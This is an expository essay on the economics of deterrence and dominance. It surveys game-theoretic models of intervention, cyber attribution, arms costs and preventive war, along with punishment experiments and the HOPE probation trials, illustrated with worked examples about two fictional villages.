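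To find that point, let i be the intensity of force, A what each unit of it costs Highfield, and g(i) what Lowfield loses per period of intervention. Let η be what trying costs Lowfield, and D what Highfield loses per period because it is worse than Lowfield at preventing disturbances. The best intensity satisfies

A/g′(i) = (D + Ai)/(g(i) − η)

The left side is Highfield's cost of hurting Lowfield by one more unit through harsher force, and the right side is its cost of doing so through a longer intervention. If the two differ, Highfield can do better by shifting toward the method with the lower cost.

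Suppose A = 1, D = 2, η = 1 and g(i) = 2 + 2√i. The table compares a period of intervention with a period of cooperation.

| Intensity (i) | Lowfield's loss | Highfield's loss | Lowfield's loss per unit of Highfield's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 7 | 11 | 0.64 |

Highfield will accept only a limited total loss before it prefers direct control, so the most frightening punishment it can credibly threaten has an intensity of 1, where the figure in the last column is highest. A more frightening punishment lets Highfield forgive more disturbances, so interventions are rarest at this intensity.

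Some of the model's predictions support the idea that a strong power can rule with little force. If using force becomes less burdensome for Highfield, its interventions become harsher but less frequent. If both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, interventions nearly disappear, though each one lasts longer. Like Mirrlees's result, this second prediction requires the largest disturbances to be overwhelming evidence of slacking, so it could fail if a few canal banks burst. But if trying becomes harder for Lowfield, perhaps because the patrols make its leaders unpopular, interventions become both harsher and more frequent.

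Highfield might also have better tools than troops. If Lowfield could pay unlimited fines, Highfield would never need to intervene, because a fine brings in money while an intervention harms both sides. If local rulers were easy to replace, Highfield would dismiss them instead of intervening. When Padró i Miquel and Yared let the government make payments, they find that sufficiently patient players can settle into a pattern of rewards without interventions. But the players may instead end up in the cycle of interventions, depending on how many large disturbances happen early.

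The cycle depends on Highfield punishing Lowfield after a large disturbance, even though both sides know that Lowfield tried to prevent it and both would gain by skipping the punishment. Padró i Miquel and Yared acknowledge that their equilibrium doesn't survive if the two sides can always renegotiate like this. Only permanent direct control does, so if Highfield were unwilling to punish a village it knows to be innocent, Highfield would end up occupying the village.

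### Not knowing who did it

Highfield knows which village to punish, but victims of cyberattacks often don't know who attacked them. In 1998 the United States blamed Iraq for attacks on military computer networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, use this case to illustrate misidentification, which they distinguish from false alarms and from attacks that the victim never notices.

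In their model, a defender gains by retaliating against the right attacker but loses by hitting the wrong one, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough. Unlike the power in the alarm example, it won't punish a target it believes to be innocent. That makes complete deterrence impossible if there are false alarms. If nobody ever attacked, the defender would know that every alarm was false and would ignore them all, so attacking would be safe.

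One of their examples has a single attacker, who gains 1/3 from an attack and loses 1 from retaliation. An alarm goes off with probability 3/4 after an attack and 1/4 otherwise, and the defender is willing to retaliate if it thinks the chance of an attack is at least one half. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks a quarter of the time, just often enough that half of all alarms are real. The defender retaliates after two-thirds of alarms, which makes the attacker indifferent between attacking and holding back.

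| | Defender decides after each alarm | Defender commits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1/4 of periods | 0 |
| Retaliation against a guilty attacker | 1/8 of periods | 0 |
| Retaliation against an innocent one | 1/8 of periods | 1/6 of periods |

The right-hand column shows what would happen if the defender could commit to retaliating after slightly more than two-thirds of alarms. The attacks would stop and there would be less retaliation overall, but all of it would hit innocent parties. Baliga and colleagues find more generally that commitment reduces attacks, though the defender's best policy may be to retaliate less often after some especially ambiguous signals.

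Better evidence can weaken deterrence if the defender can't commit. Suppose American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use and that appears in a quarter of their attacks. When an alarm goes off and the snippet is missing, the alarm looks more likely to be false, so the investigators are less willing to retaliate. In the single-attacker example, this raises the frequency of attacks from a quarter to a third. Reducing false alarms, by contrast, always strengthens deterrence in the model.

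When an attack could have come from several countries, each can hide behind the others. According to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a good disguise because it was already a prime suspect. When one country attacks more often, suspicion shifts to it from the others, so they attack more too. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always retaliated against Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

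The attackers' situation resembles Kleiman's rowdy classroom, where each child is safer from punishment when the others misbehave. But the classroom could settle into either quiet or chaos, while this model has only one equilibrium. If every attacker became twice as active, none would look less suspicious compared with the rest, so they couldn't all become safer at once.

Improved detection can still lead to a collapse. In another example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, it does not detect a third of Israeli attacks. The rest produce a signal that usually points to Israel, and a different signal comes only from Saudi attacks. Iran retaliates after either signal, which deters some attacks by each country.

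Then Iran starts to detect the attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. After a Saudi-looking attack, it can no longer be 75% sure that Saudi Arabia was responsible, so it stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli. Iran's confidence that Israel is responsible for an Israeli-looking attack then falls below 75%, so it stops retaliating altogether. Israel had been attacking at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Both now attack at every opportunity, which leaves Iran worse off than when it detected fewer attacks.

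Milder weapons can also weaken deterrence. A defender that is unsure whom to blame may be tempted to use a small punishment where it would once have used a large one, and attackers who expect this have less to fear. Schelling's advice to choose the smallest punishment that deters is therefore harder to follow when the culprit is uncertain. The punishment has to be large enough to deter attackers who expect to be misidentified, yet small enough that the defender is willing to inflict it on someone who may be innocent.

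## What it costs to keep unused force ready

Even if the car park attendant never made a mistake and no driver ever parked without a permit, the owner would still pay $30 a day for the truck and the attendant. That comes to about $110,000 over ten years. A strong gate might cost half as much, and once it was up, the owner could return the truck and let the attendant go.

A state that pays every year to deter a rival usually can't end that cost by building a barrier, but it can try to end it by eliminating the rival. It may therefore have a reason to fight even if its threats work perfectly.

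### When deterrence works but costs too much

Economists' models of conflict usually include spending on arms but leave out the decision to attack. Powell's model includes both. In each period, two states have resources that add up to 1, and each spends some of its share on arms and consumes the rest. If they fight, the winner eliminates the loser, takes over its resources and never buys arms again, but the war permanently destroys some of the resources.

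If both sides are very patient, at least one of them prefers war when

d < m1 + m2 + (1 − d)[p(m1\*, m2) − p(m1, m2\*)]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | Share of all resources that a war destroys, in every later period |
| m1, m2 | What each side spends on arms in every period of peace |
| m1\*, m2\* | What each side would spend if it were about to attack |
| p(m1\*, m2) | Side 1's chance of winning if it arms for an attack and side 2 doesn't |
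| p(m1, m2\*) | Side 1's chance of winning if side 2 arms for an attack and side 1 doesn't |

The part in brackets is the advantage of being the one to prepare and attack. Multiplying it by 1 − d gives its value in resources that survive the war.

This condition, unlike the one for preventive war, can hold without any shift in power. Suppose Highfield and Lowfield have both stopped growing and together produce 100 a year. A war would permanently reduce that output by 5 a year. Highfield would win 95% of the time, whoever attacked.

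| | Highfield | Lowfield | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Spending on arms | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Consumption in peace | 88 | 6 | 94 |
| Expected consumption after a war | 90.25 | 4.75 | 95 |

Highfield does better by attacking. Lowfield could try to buy it off, but Highfield would want another 2.25 a year, and Lowfield would rather fight than give up more than 1.25. No other division would prevent war either, because peace leaves only 94 to share and the villages expect a total of 95 from war.

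A loss of 5% a year can be large enough to fight a war over because it lasts forever. If the villages value each year at 95% of the year before, losing 5 a year is as bad as losing 100 at once, which is everything they both produce in a year. Spending 6 a year on arms is worse, equivalent to losing 120 at once.

Neither village can safely cut its spending alone, even though peace would leave 96 and there would be no reason to fight if both cut their arms from 6 to 4. Powell's earlier work shows that in a peaceful equilibrium each side arms just enough to make the other indifferent between attacking and keeping the peace, so a village that armed any less would give the other a reason to attack.

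Even a joint cut in arms might not prevent war if attacking first brings an advantage. Suppose the villages cut arms spending to 4% of all resources, but Highfield would win 96% of the time if it attacked and only 94% if Lowfield did. The advantage of attacking first is worth 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9% of all resources. Adding the 4% spent on arms gives 5.9%, more than the 5% a war would destroy, so one side would again prefer war.

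Weapons that favor the attacker may also reduce the damage a war does. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) finds that wars tend to be shorter, more decisive and less costly when attackers have a greater advantage. This benefits states already at war. But for two states deciding whether to fight, a greater attacker's advantage lowers d and raises the value of attacking, and both changes make Powell's condition easier to satisfy.

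### Eisenhower's letter

President Dwight Eisenhower worried about the cost of deterrence in a 1953 letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, which Powell quotes. To deter the Soviet Union, the United States would have to be constantly ready to inflict greater losses than it suffered. Eisenhower seems to have thought this would work, but he feared that the expense, if it went on indefinitely, would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Americans might then have to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start the war themselves at the best moment.

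The letter shows that a leader who expected deterrence to succeed could still consider war because of what deterrence cost. But Eisenhower also had a motive for preventive war, because he was writing about a war to be fought before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He did not start that war.

Instead, Eisenhower's government looked for a cheaper way to deter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Massive Retaliation* recounts that he took office convinced that the Soviet Union wanted to bankrupt the United States by stirring up local wars against its allies. In January 1954 Dulles (1954), in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, announced that the United States would rely on a "massive retaliatory power" to protect its allies. It would avoid tying down its land forces permanently in places like Korea and Europe, because doing so might lead to "practical bankruptcy". According to an official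 history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the resulting policy, called the New Look, put atomic striking power ahead of conventional forces and cut the number of men and units, partly to save money.

In the cost formula C = K + M + qe, the New Look reduced K, the cost of keeping force ready, by choosing a punishment with an enormous e. But a threat of nuclear war over a border skirmish is harder to believe than a threat to send a division. Critics complained that the policy would take minor crises to the brink of nuclear war. A power that saves on ready force this way needs its threats to work nearly every time.

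### Why peace can be expensive

*Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) generalizes Powell's mechanism. The costs of peace are enough to cause war by themselves if and only if the two sides expect them to be higher than the costs of war. Arms are one of these costs. Another is what outsiders impose while a dispute lasts, such as sanctions they would lift if one side got rid of the other.

Coe's remaining source of costs is predation, which matters most to a power that lives off its targets. If Highfield takes half of Lowfield's harvest every year, Lowfield's farmers keep only half of what any extra work produces, so they plant less, and there is less grain for both villages. The formula for C leaves out this loss because Highfield doesn't pay it to anyone, but the loss could easily be larger than the cost of the soldiers who collect the tribute.

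Coe uses these ideas to explain real wars. He argues that the American War of Independence happened because Britain had begun to prey on the colonies and the colonists expected more predation. He also argues that international sanctions caused the civil conflicts inside Iraq after 1991. He attributes the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 to the expense of maintaining the balance of power with Iraq. Coe had worked in the American defense community, and none of the academic explanations of that war matched what he had heard policy advisers discuss in Washington.

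Coe's argument is compatible with the usual explanations of the Iraq War, such as suspicion of secret weapons. Coe himself notes that if the United States had been sure that Iraq wasn't arming and never would, it could have stopped paying to contain it. Secrets and untrustworthy promises make peace expensive, and states then choose between paying for an armed peace and fighting, depending on which they expect to cost less. But a government that badly underestimates the cost of a war may start one that costs far more than the peace it replaces.

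A war could therefore leave both sides better off on average. Suppose peace gave Highfield 89.75 to consume and Lowfield 4.25, still 94 in total. Each could then expect to gain 0.5 a year by fighting. In models where peace costs nothing, by contrast, at least one side always has reason to regret a war as soon as it starts. Coe concludes that outsiders who prevent a war by making it more expensive, for instance through sanctions, may do harm unless they also make peace cheaper.

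This conclusion depends heavily on how the villages feel about risk. Lowfield's expected 4.75 comes from a 5% chance of getting everything and a 95% chance of elimination, and few villages would give up a guaranteed 4.25 for that. The example also counts destruction only as lost production, and leaders who do the same will find war attractive much too often.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) helps explain why arms spending can get so large. When a state arms to deter a rival, it has less left to enjoy in peacetime, so peace is worth less to it and attacking looks better by comparison. Its rival then needs more arms to deter it, which makes peace worth less to the rival too.

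Suppose that whenever one village spends 1 more on arms, the other has to spend 0.5 more to deter it. If Highfield adds 2, Lowfield has to add 1, Highfield another 0.5, and so on, until together they have added 4. If each had to match 90% of the other's increase, the total would be 20. If each had to match all of it, spending would rise without limit, and sooner or later one of the villages would prefer to fight.

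The arms feedback in Fearon's model can arise even when states know their rivals' aims. Many theories of arms races instead start from states that want only to keep what they have but can't be sure that their rivals feel the same. In Fearon's model, arms also help states get their way in other disputes, so states have a reason to buy more than they need for deterrence. States can agree to limit this competition, but only as long as neither becomes so weak that the other would rather attack. In a correction to the article, Fearon writes that when one state comes to value territory more, the other's level of arms "tends to increase".

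### Whether victory ends the need for arms

Highfield's reason to attack in the earlier example depends on Powell's assumption that the winner never needs arms again. If that is true, getting rid of Lowfield ends the standing cost for good, and Highfield can consume 95 a year.

But Highfield might need a garrison to hold Lowfield's land. Coe counts any such expense that continues after the war as part of the cost of the war. Because war leaves only 1 a year more than peace, a garrison that cost more than 1, a sixth of what the villages were already spending on arms, would remove the reason to fight.

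New rivals can also appear. Suppose there is some chance each year that one does, after which Highfield must pay 6 a year to deter it, as before. The table compares the arms spending the war saves with what the war destroys, again counting each year as worth 95% of the year before.

| Yearly chance of a new rival | Value of the arms saved | Value of what the war destroys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 |
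| 1% | 101 | 100 |
| 2% | 87 | 100 |
| 5% | 62 | 100 |
| 10% | 41 | 100 |

The war stops being worthwhile if new rivals appear more often than about once a century. If Highfield were more patient, rivals would have to be even rarer for the war to be worthwhile, because Highfield would care more about the distant years in which it had to rearm. The war might also bring a new rival sooner, since other villages that saw Highfield destroy its neighbor would have good reason to arm.

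A power with many weak targets may save almost nothing by removing one, even if nobody replaces it. A car park owner needs a truck whether there are ten drivers to deter or nine. The standing cost falls substantially only when the last target, or at least the strongest, is gone. Powell's mechanism therefore seems most dangerous when a dominant power faces a single rival that is expensive to deter, as the United States did under Eisenhower, and much less dangerous when it keeps order among dozens of small ones.

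### What a more credible threat can save

A believed threat can bring qe, the cost of punishing, close to zero and also reduce K. The car park owner could send back five of the six trucks once drivers expected each other to stay away, and West Berlin needed only a small garrison.

But the owner has to keep the last truck and the attendant. If drivers found out that the truck was gone, the sign would stop deterring them, however often the owner had towed cars in the past. Slantchev's *Military Threats* argues that states can't coerce cheaply, and that gunboat diplomacy probably fails unless the gunboats could make a difference in a real fight. Rich and powerful states may even need to mobilize far more force than the issue seems to deserve. Keeping the peace, Slantchev writes, may require armed forces that are "both costly and unused".

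Slantchev also finds that well-chosen military threats can both get a powerful state better terms and lower the risk of war, so the money isn't necessarily wasted. But leaders may look at the expense and decide that it would be easier to fight. They may do this by mistake if they overestimate the force needed to make the other side give in. Slantchev opens the book with a remark by the Russian statesman Count Witte that prudent preparation for war, together with wise policy, prevents all but the most serious wars. Witte was talking about Russia's preparations just before its war with Japan in 1904.

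The dominant power's threats also don't reduce what its targets spend on arms. In the village example, Lowfield spends 2 of the 6 that goes on arms, because it doesn't trust Highfield. A believable assurance from Highfield would give it a reason to spend less, but a more frightening threat would not. If Lowfield felt safe enough to cut its arms from 2 to 0.5, peace would leave 95.5 to share, which is more than the villages could expect from a war. That peace would depend on Highfield leaving a nearly defenseless neighbor alone.

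## What experiments show

If credible threats mostly work, people who know somebody can punish them should start to behave, and punishment should become rare. Economists have tested this in laboratories with small sums of money, and several American courts have tested it on people who could go to jail.

### Punishment among equals

*The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), by the economists Gächter, Renner and Sefton, describes a game that 207 people played in groups of three. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to invest in a common fund. Each invested token paid half a token to each of the three players, so the investor lost half a token while the group's total rose by half a token. Each player finished the round with 20 tokens if nobody invested and 30 if everybody invested everything.

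In some groups, players could also spend one token to take three from another player. Some games lasted ten rounds and others fifty, and the players knew which length they were playing. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports the differences between groups that could punish and groups that couldn't. The last two rows of the table follow from those differences, because each player ends up half a token better off for every extra token that all three invest.

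| Effect of allowing punishment, in tokens per player per round | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | +3.6 | +9.6 |
| Earnings | −4.7 | about +3 |
| Gain from the extra investment | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Loss to punishment, counting both fees and fines | 6.5 | about 1.8 |

In the short games, punishment destroyed more than three times as much as the extra cooperation produced. In the long games, cooperation rose more and punishment destroyed much less.

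Even in their first ten rounds, players in the long games invested more and punished more lightly than players whose games would end after ten, presumably because they had more to gain from a cooperative group. But they still had to pay to enforce good behavior before they benefited from it. Reason's *Spare the Rod, Spoil Society* notes that groups with punishment earned less in the early rounds than groups without it, and that the cost of punishing later fell almost to zero. Kleiman's warning that a power getting tougher will punish more before it punishes less seems to hold here too.

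Earnings collapsed in the fiftieth and final round. Some players tried to free-ride, while others punished people knowing that nobody could respond. The chain store faced the same problem in its last few towns.

The game made punishing unusually safe, because players could punish only once per round, anonymously, and their victims couldn't retaliate. Gächter and other colleagues ran shorter games in 16 societies and found that some freeloaders took revenge on those who punished them, especially in Muscat, Greece and Saudi Arabia. Groups with such feuds earned much less. Engelmann and Nikiforakis also point to evolutionary models in which punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, when players have more ways to punish.

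A dominant power has less reason to fear revenge than a student playing with 20 tokens, but it may have more reason to worry about noisy signals. *Gun for hire* (Andreoni and Gee, 2012) mentions a finding that allowing punishment reduced both contributions and earnings when players saw only a noisy signal of what the others had contributed.

### A punisher above the group

Andreoni and Gee's own experiment comes closer to dominance, because its punisher was outside the group. Their 192 subjects played in groups of four and changed partners every round. Each player had five tokens and earned $3 for each one kept. Each contributed token paid $2 to every member of the group. Players earned $16 each if nobody contributed and $41 each if everybody contributed everything.

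The punisher was a computer that fined only the lowest contributor, by just enough that the player would have earned more by being second lowest. Suppose three players contribute four tokens and the fourth contributes two. Keeping the two extra tokens earns the fourth player $6 more than the others, but the computer then takes $9. If all four contributed the same amount but held something back, it fined each of them $3, and if all four contributed everything, it fined nobody.

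Nobody wants to be the lowest contributor, so each player tries to give slightly more than the lowest, until all of them contribute all five tokens. Kleiman's announced order works similarly, except that here the players' own behavior decides who comes first. Andreoni and Gee compare the rule to a police officer who stops only the fastest car on the road.

The first ten rounds had no punishment, and then the computer started fining people. Average contributions rose from 1.56 tokens to 4.57, and earnings rose from $23.82 to $37.28 a round. In theory nobody should have paid a fine, but fines averaged $1.06 per player per round, so enforcement still had a small cost.

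Other groups had to pay $2 in total to hire the computer, and they did so 85% of the time. The table compares these groups with groups whose members could only punish each other.

| Average per player per round | Players punish each other | Group can hire the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution (out of 5 tokens) | 4.11 | 4.16 |
| Cost of enforcement, including any hiring fee | $5.86 | $1.35 |
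| Earnings | $30.69 | $35.44 |

Both kinds of punishment produced about the same cooperation, but punishment by the computer cost less than a quarter as much. In rounds when a group hired the computer, each player paid roughly $0.67 toward the fee and $0.90 in fines. The fee, a standing cost, was about three-quarters as large as the fines.

Groups that could both hire the computer and punish each other hired it 72% of the time. Their average cost of punishing each other was $1.03 a round, compared with $4.74 in groups that couldn't hire it. When the computer was in charge, private punishment had stopped by round 19 of 20. Andreoni and Gee attribute most of the gain in earnings to this decline in private punishment. A dominant power could therefore reduce the total amount of punishment, even while carrying out a fair amount itself, if its targets would otherwise punish each other.

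But the computer never made mistakes and couldn't fine a group whose members had all contributed everything, so the experiment tested a threat that came with a perfect assurance. Andreoni and Gee acknowledge that a human enforcer might abuse the position, which would make it important to keep the enforcer weak.

### Short jail terms in Hawaii

The best-known test outside the laboratory began in 2004, when Steven Alm, a judge in Hawaii, changed how his court handled probation violations. Under ordinary probation, officers often tolerated repeated violations until they lost patience and asked the judge for a long prison sentence. Alm's program, Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), instead imposed a few days in jail for every violation, starting with the first.

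The judge warned participants of the consequences in open court. Every weekday morning they called a hotline to learn whether they had a drug test that day. New participants took about six random tests a month, instead of one they knew about in advance. Anyone who failed went straight into custody, and most hearings took place within 72 hours.

In *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, Hawken and Kleiman (2009) found almost exactly what Kleiman's theory predicts. New participants were more likely to go to jail than people on ordinary probation, but after a month or two they took less effort to supervise. More than half of the pilot participants never missed or failed a test in their first year. The share of positive tests fell from 53% to 9% within three months and to 4% within six. Longer first sentences had no effect on compliance, and once the judges learned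 this, their sentences became more alike.

The program also grew gradually, as Kleiman recommends. It started with 35 people and took four years to reach 1,500, because a court can punish every violation only while violations are rare.

A randomized trial confirmed the early results. Bulman reports in *Hawaii HOPE* that after one year, 21% of participants had a new arrest, compared with 47% of people on ordinary probation. Judges had revoked probation for 7% of participants and 15% of the comparison group. Participants' sentences averaged 138 days, about half the comparison group's average. Hawken and Kleiman estimated that the program saved more than $6,000 per person per year in prison costs and cost an extra $1,400 to run.

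By 2015, 28 states had programs like it. The enthusiasm was somewhat greater than the evidence justified, and much of that evidence came from researchers who were among the program's strongest supporters.

### The same program in four other counties

The federal government then paid for a larger trial in one county each in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, randomly assigned 1,504 people to HOPE or ordinary probation.

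| | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |
| Went to jail | 82% | 56% |
| Average number of jail stays | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Average days in jail | 47 | 33 |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant. HOPE did improve some behavior that officers could easily check. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018), 30% of participants missed a visit to their probation officer, compared with 44% of the others, and participants were more likely to pay their fines. They also seem to have used fewer drugs, though the tests that allow a fair comparison a year after enrollment covered only 149 people. CrimeSolutions, a government website that rates crime programs, lists the replication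 as "Ineffective".

The theory predicts that punishment becomes rare when it is certain. The jail figures fit this prediction less well than the arrest figures do, because the courts made their threat more certain and then had to carry it out nearly three times as often.

Some of this probably reflects better detection. HOPE participants took 26,991 drug tests and the comparison group took 4,942, so the courts found violations that ordinary probation would have missed. But Hawaii also tested people far more often, and the extra punishment faded quickly there.

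Perhaps ordinary probation in these counties was already quite strict. Probation officers in one of them could impose short jail stays without asking a judge. People in both groups told interviewers that they expected their officer to notice violations and have them arrested, so HOPE could make the threat only somewhat more believable. This explanation fits Arkansas less well, because jail was the next recorded event there after 60% of violations under HOPE and only 11% under ordinary probation. Even so, CrimeSolutions reports that HOPE participants in Arkansas had fewer arrests but were more likely to have a new conviction.

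The counties may also have copied the program badly. Hawken and Kleiman had warned that a less skillful version might not work, and that Hawaii's probation officers were unusually well trained. The four counties struggled to hold hearings within three days, but three-quarters of violators had one within a week. On most other measures they followed the model closely, with federal money and expert help that an ordinary county wouldn't have. Alm later said that HOPE was always meant to rely on a strong rehabilitation program, with jail only in support. Lattimore and colleagues reply that the government's description of the program included no such requirement, and that the four probation offices were already assessing people's needs and referring them to treatment.

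Another possibility is that the long sentence backing up the short ones wasn't frightening enough. In at least two of the counties, people who lost their probation might spend only 90 days in prison. If this weakened deterrence, severity matters more than the Hawaiian results suggested, at least for the final punishment in the series.

Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the program suits some people much better than others. In their interviews, it seemed to help people who had rarely been in jail and people who were tired of going there. Those in between had been to prison often enough not to fear it and had little in their lives that a few days in jail could disrupt. Most of those interviewed knew what would happen if they broke the rules but didn't give it much thought. The interview sample was small and perhaps unrepresentative. Differences between people also don't easily explain why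 Hawaii did better, since its participants averaged 14 earlier arrests, compared with seven in the four counties.

The simplest explanation may be that HOPE never reduced crime as much as it first appeared to. A longer follow-up in Hawaii found new charges against 42% of participants and 47% of the comparison group, which wasn't a significant difference, although participants were about half as likely to have their probation revoked. *Behavioral Science Critique of HOPE* (Cook, 2016) describes a similar trial with 400 high-risk people in Delaware that also found little effect on arrests or incarceration. A statewide program in Washington did reduce time in prison, but it overlapped with marijuana legalization, which could account for some of the improvement.

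Kleiman's inverted U is consistent with both outcomes. Hawaii might have made punishment certain enough to reach the far side of the curve, where violations are rare, while the four counties stayed near the top, where a stricter regime punishes more people. In those counties, jail directly followed 59% of recorded violations under HOPE and 24% under ordinary probation. Those figures would fit this explanation, although 59% is probably too low, because Texas recorded a second violation when somebody missed a test and then failed to turn themselves in. But a theory that can explain success and failure equally well doesn't much help a government decide whether to get tougher. It would have to predict where the top of the curve is, and nobody did so for these four counties.

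The trial also showed that monitoring burdens people who obey. Participants said the hardest part of HOPE was fitting frequent drug tests around their jobs, and some lost their jobs over it. The formula for the cost of dominance omits this burden, because M covers only what the power itself spends on monitoring.

### Preventive war in the laboratory

In these studies, the people who might be punished never became strong enough to threaten the punisher. Other experiments let the balance of power change. In a laboratory study by the political scientist Kai Quek, a commitment problem sharply raised the rate of conflict, while private information made no significant difference. This supports the suspicion that broken promises are more dangerous than secrets for a power whose strength everyone can see.

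Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, built a game around the commitment problem. A rising player and a declining player divide one pie now and another later. Each time, the rising player makes an offer and the declining player either accepts it or fights. Fighting at either stage puts both pies at stake, cancels any earlier division and costs each player C. If the declining player's chance of winning at the first stage is P, the theory predicts war whenever

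2P − C > 1

Suppose P is 0.8 and C is 0.4. If the declining player fights immediately, it can expect 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2. The rising player can offer at most the whole first pie, which is worth 1. The rising player has no reason to offer more at the second stage, because the declining player's chance of winning falls to 0.2 and fighting then would gain it nothing. The declining player therefore attacks at once, and the rising player can expect zero. If the rising player could commit to giving up 0.3 of the second pie as well, the declining player would get 1.3 and the rising player would keep 0.7, which both would prefer to war.

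In theory, every pair should fight with these numbers, and no pair should if C rose to 0.7. As predicted, real players fought less often when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could bind itself to a later offer, but the differences were modest compared with the theory's all-or-nothing change.

Letting players send each other messages reduced conflict, even though the messages were not binding, and so did repeated play with the same partner. Abbink and colleagues take these results as a sign that a rising power and a ruling one can avoid war. They may be right, but players who like to cooperate in a laboratory have much less to lose from misplaced trust than governments do.

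The cost of fighting mattered more. When it was very high, preventive war almost disappeared as long as the rising player made the largest possible offer at the first stage. Wars became more common when the cost was low, as in the example of Highfield and Lowfield.

Earlier experiments that Abbink and colleagues review give mixed evidence on whether non-binding promises reduce conflict. In one, side payments reduced conflict only if they were binding. In another, players could agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin, and this sometimes prevented a fight even though the loser was free to ignore the result.

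Patience seems to have opposite effects in the two groups of experiments. Gächter and colleagues found that a long future made punishment worthwhile and eventually rare. Tingley (2011) varied how much future rounds were worth in a bargaining game with no fixed end. According to Abbink and colleagues, preventive wars in that game became more common when future rounds were worth more, as the theory predicts. A patient dominant power might therefore punish weak targets very little but be more willing to attack a rising power.

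### Games without an overwhelming player

Most of these players were roughly equal, and none could ruin another. Andreoni and Gee's subjects earned $28 on average and knew they would leave with at least $7. A player who lost a war in the Nottingham game lost two imaginary pies and could play again in the next round. A government that faces destruction might be much more cautious than these players, or might fight sooner because it would get no second chance.

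The games also ended within hours. Fifty rounds are enough for players to learn that freeloading brings a fine, but they don't show whether people would still believe in the threat after thirty years without a fine, when fewer of them would remember seeing anyone punished.

Only the probation trials involved overwhelming power and serious penalties. Probationers had no means of overpowering a county court, yet the courts still sent four out of five HOPE participants to jail. The courts' greater power couldn't make people think ahead or stop using drugs. States and companies probably plan more carefully than people with drug problems, so the result may not carry over to them, but it shows that near-total superiority isn't enough to make punishment rare.

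The laboratory studies also leave open whether a punisher can be too strong. In the survey experiment by Cebul and colleagues, respondents trusted China's assurance less when China was more powerful, but they were only imagining a crisis. In Andreoni and Gee's experiment, the punisher was a computer that couldn't depart from its stated rules. A better test would replace the computer with a person who could keep the fines and take money from anyone, including players who had contributed everything. The experimenters could then raise the maximum fine from $18 to everything a player had. If contributions rose and then fell as the maximum increased, that would be good evidence that overwhelming power makes obedience unsafe.

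## What the record of dominant states shows

The probation trials had data on everyone, including people who never broke a rule, but historians can't count every case in which a dominant state deterred someone. If a threat works perfectly, nobody even proposes an invasion, so archives rarely contain evidence that the threat worked. Failed threats are much easier to find, because wars followed many of them.

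### Threats that leave no trace

Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, separates general deterrence, which keeps a rival from making a challenge at all, from immediate deterrence, which tries to stop a rival that has already made one. In the car park, the sign provides general deterrence, and the attendant provides immediate deterrence by shouting a warning at a driver who pulls in anyway. Historical records mostly cover immediate deterrence.

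Suppose 100 drivers without permits pass each of two car parks. Ten badly need to park, and the other 90 are opportunists who would park only if they thought they could get away with it. At the first car park everyone believes the sign, so only the desperate ten pull in. The attendant shouts at them, and two leave. At the second, many drivers think the truck never comes, so 60 opportunists pull in along with the desperate ten. When the attendant shouts, the opportunists realize somebody is on duty, and 50 of them leave, along with two of the desperate drivers.

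| | Everyone believes the sign | Many doubt the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who pass | 100 | 100 |
| Drivers who pull in | 10 | 70 |
| Drivers who leave after a warning | 2 | 52 |
| Drivers who park | 8 | 18 |
| Success rate of warnings | 20% | 74% |

More than twice as many drivers park on the second owner's property, but a researcher who knew only about the drivers who pulled in would conclude that the second owner made much better threats. This is a selection effect, in which the process that determines which cases we see also affects how they turn out.

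Fearon argues that the same thing happens among states. Leaders who make a threat and then back down usually lose support at home, so a rival that expects strong resistance challenges only if it badly wants what is at stake. In the crises that do occur, the defender's most believable warnings therefore tend to fail most often. A more believable warning would still work better against any particular challenger, so Fearon doesn't think that credibility causes the failures.

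His main example is July 1914. Austrian leaders were already almost certain that Serbia would fight, so its mobilization was entirely believable but changed nothing. The German chancellor seems to have thought Russia about as likely as not to intervene, and Britain less likely. German leaders partly discounted Britain's warnings, but a fairly clear one on July 29 led the chancellor to urge Austria, too late, to show restraint. An earlier crisis, in 1903, ended better. Germany had sent gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, expecting the United States to stay out. When a large American fleet gathered in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although it is doubtful that President Theodore Roosevelt would have gone to war.

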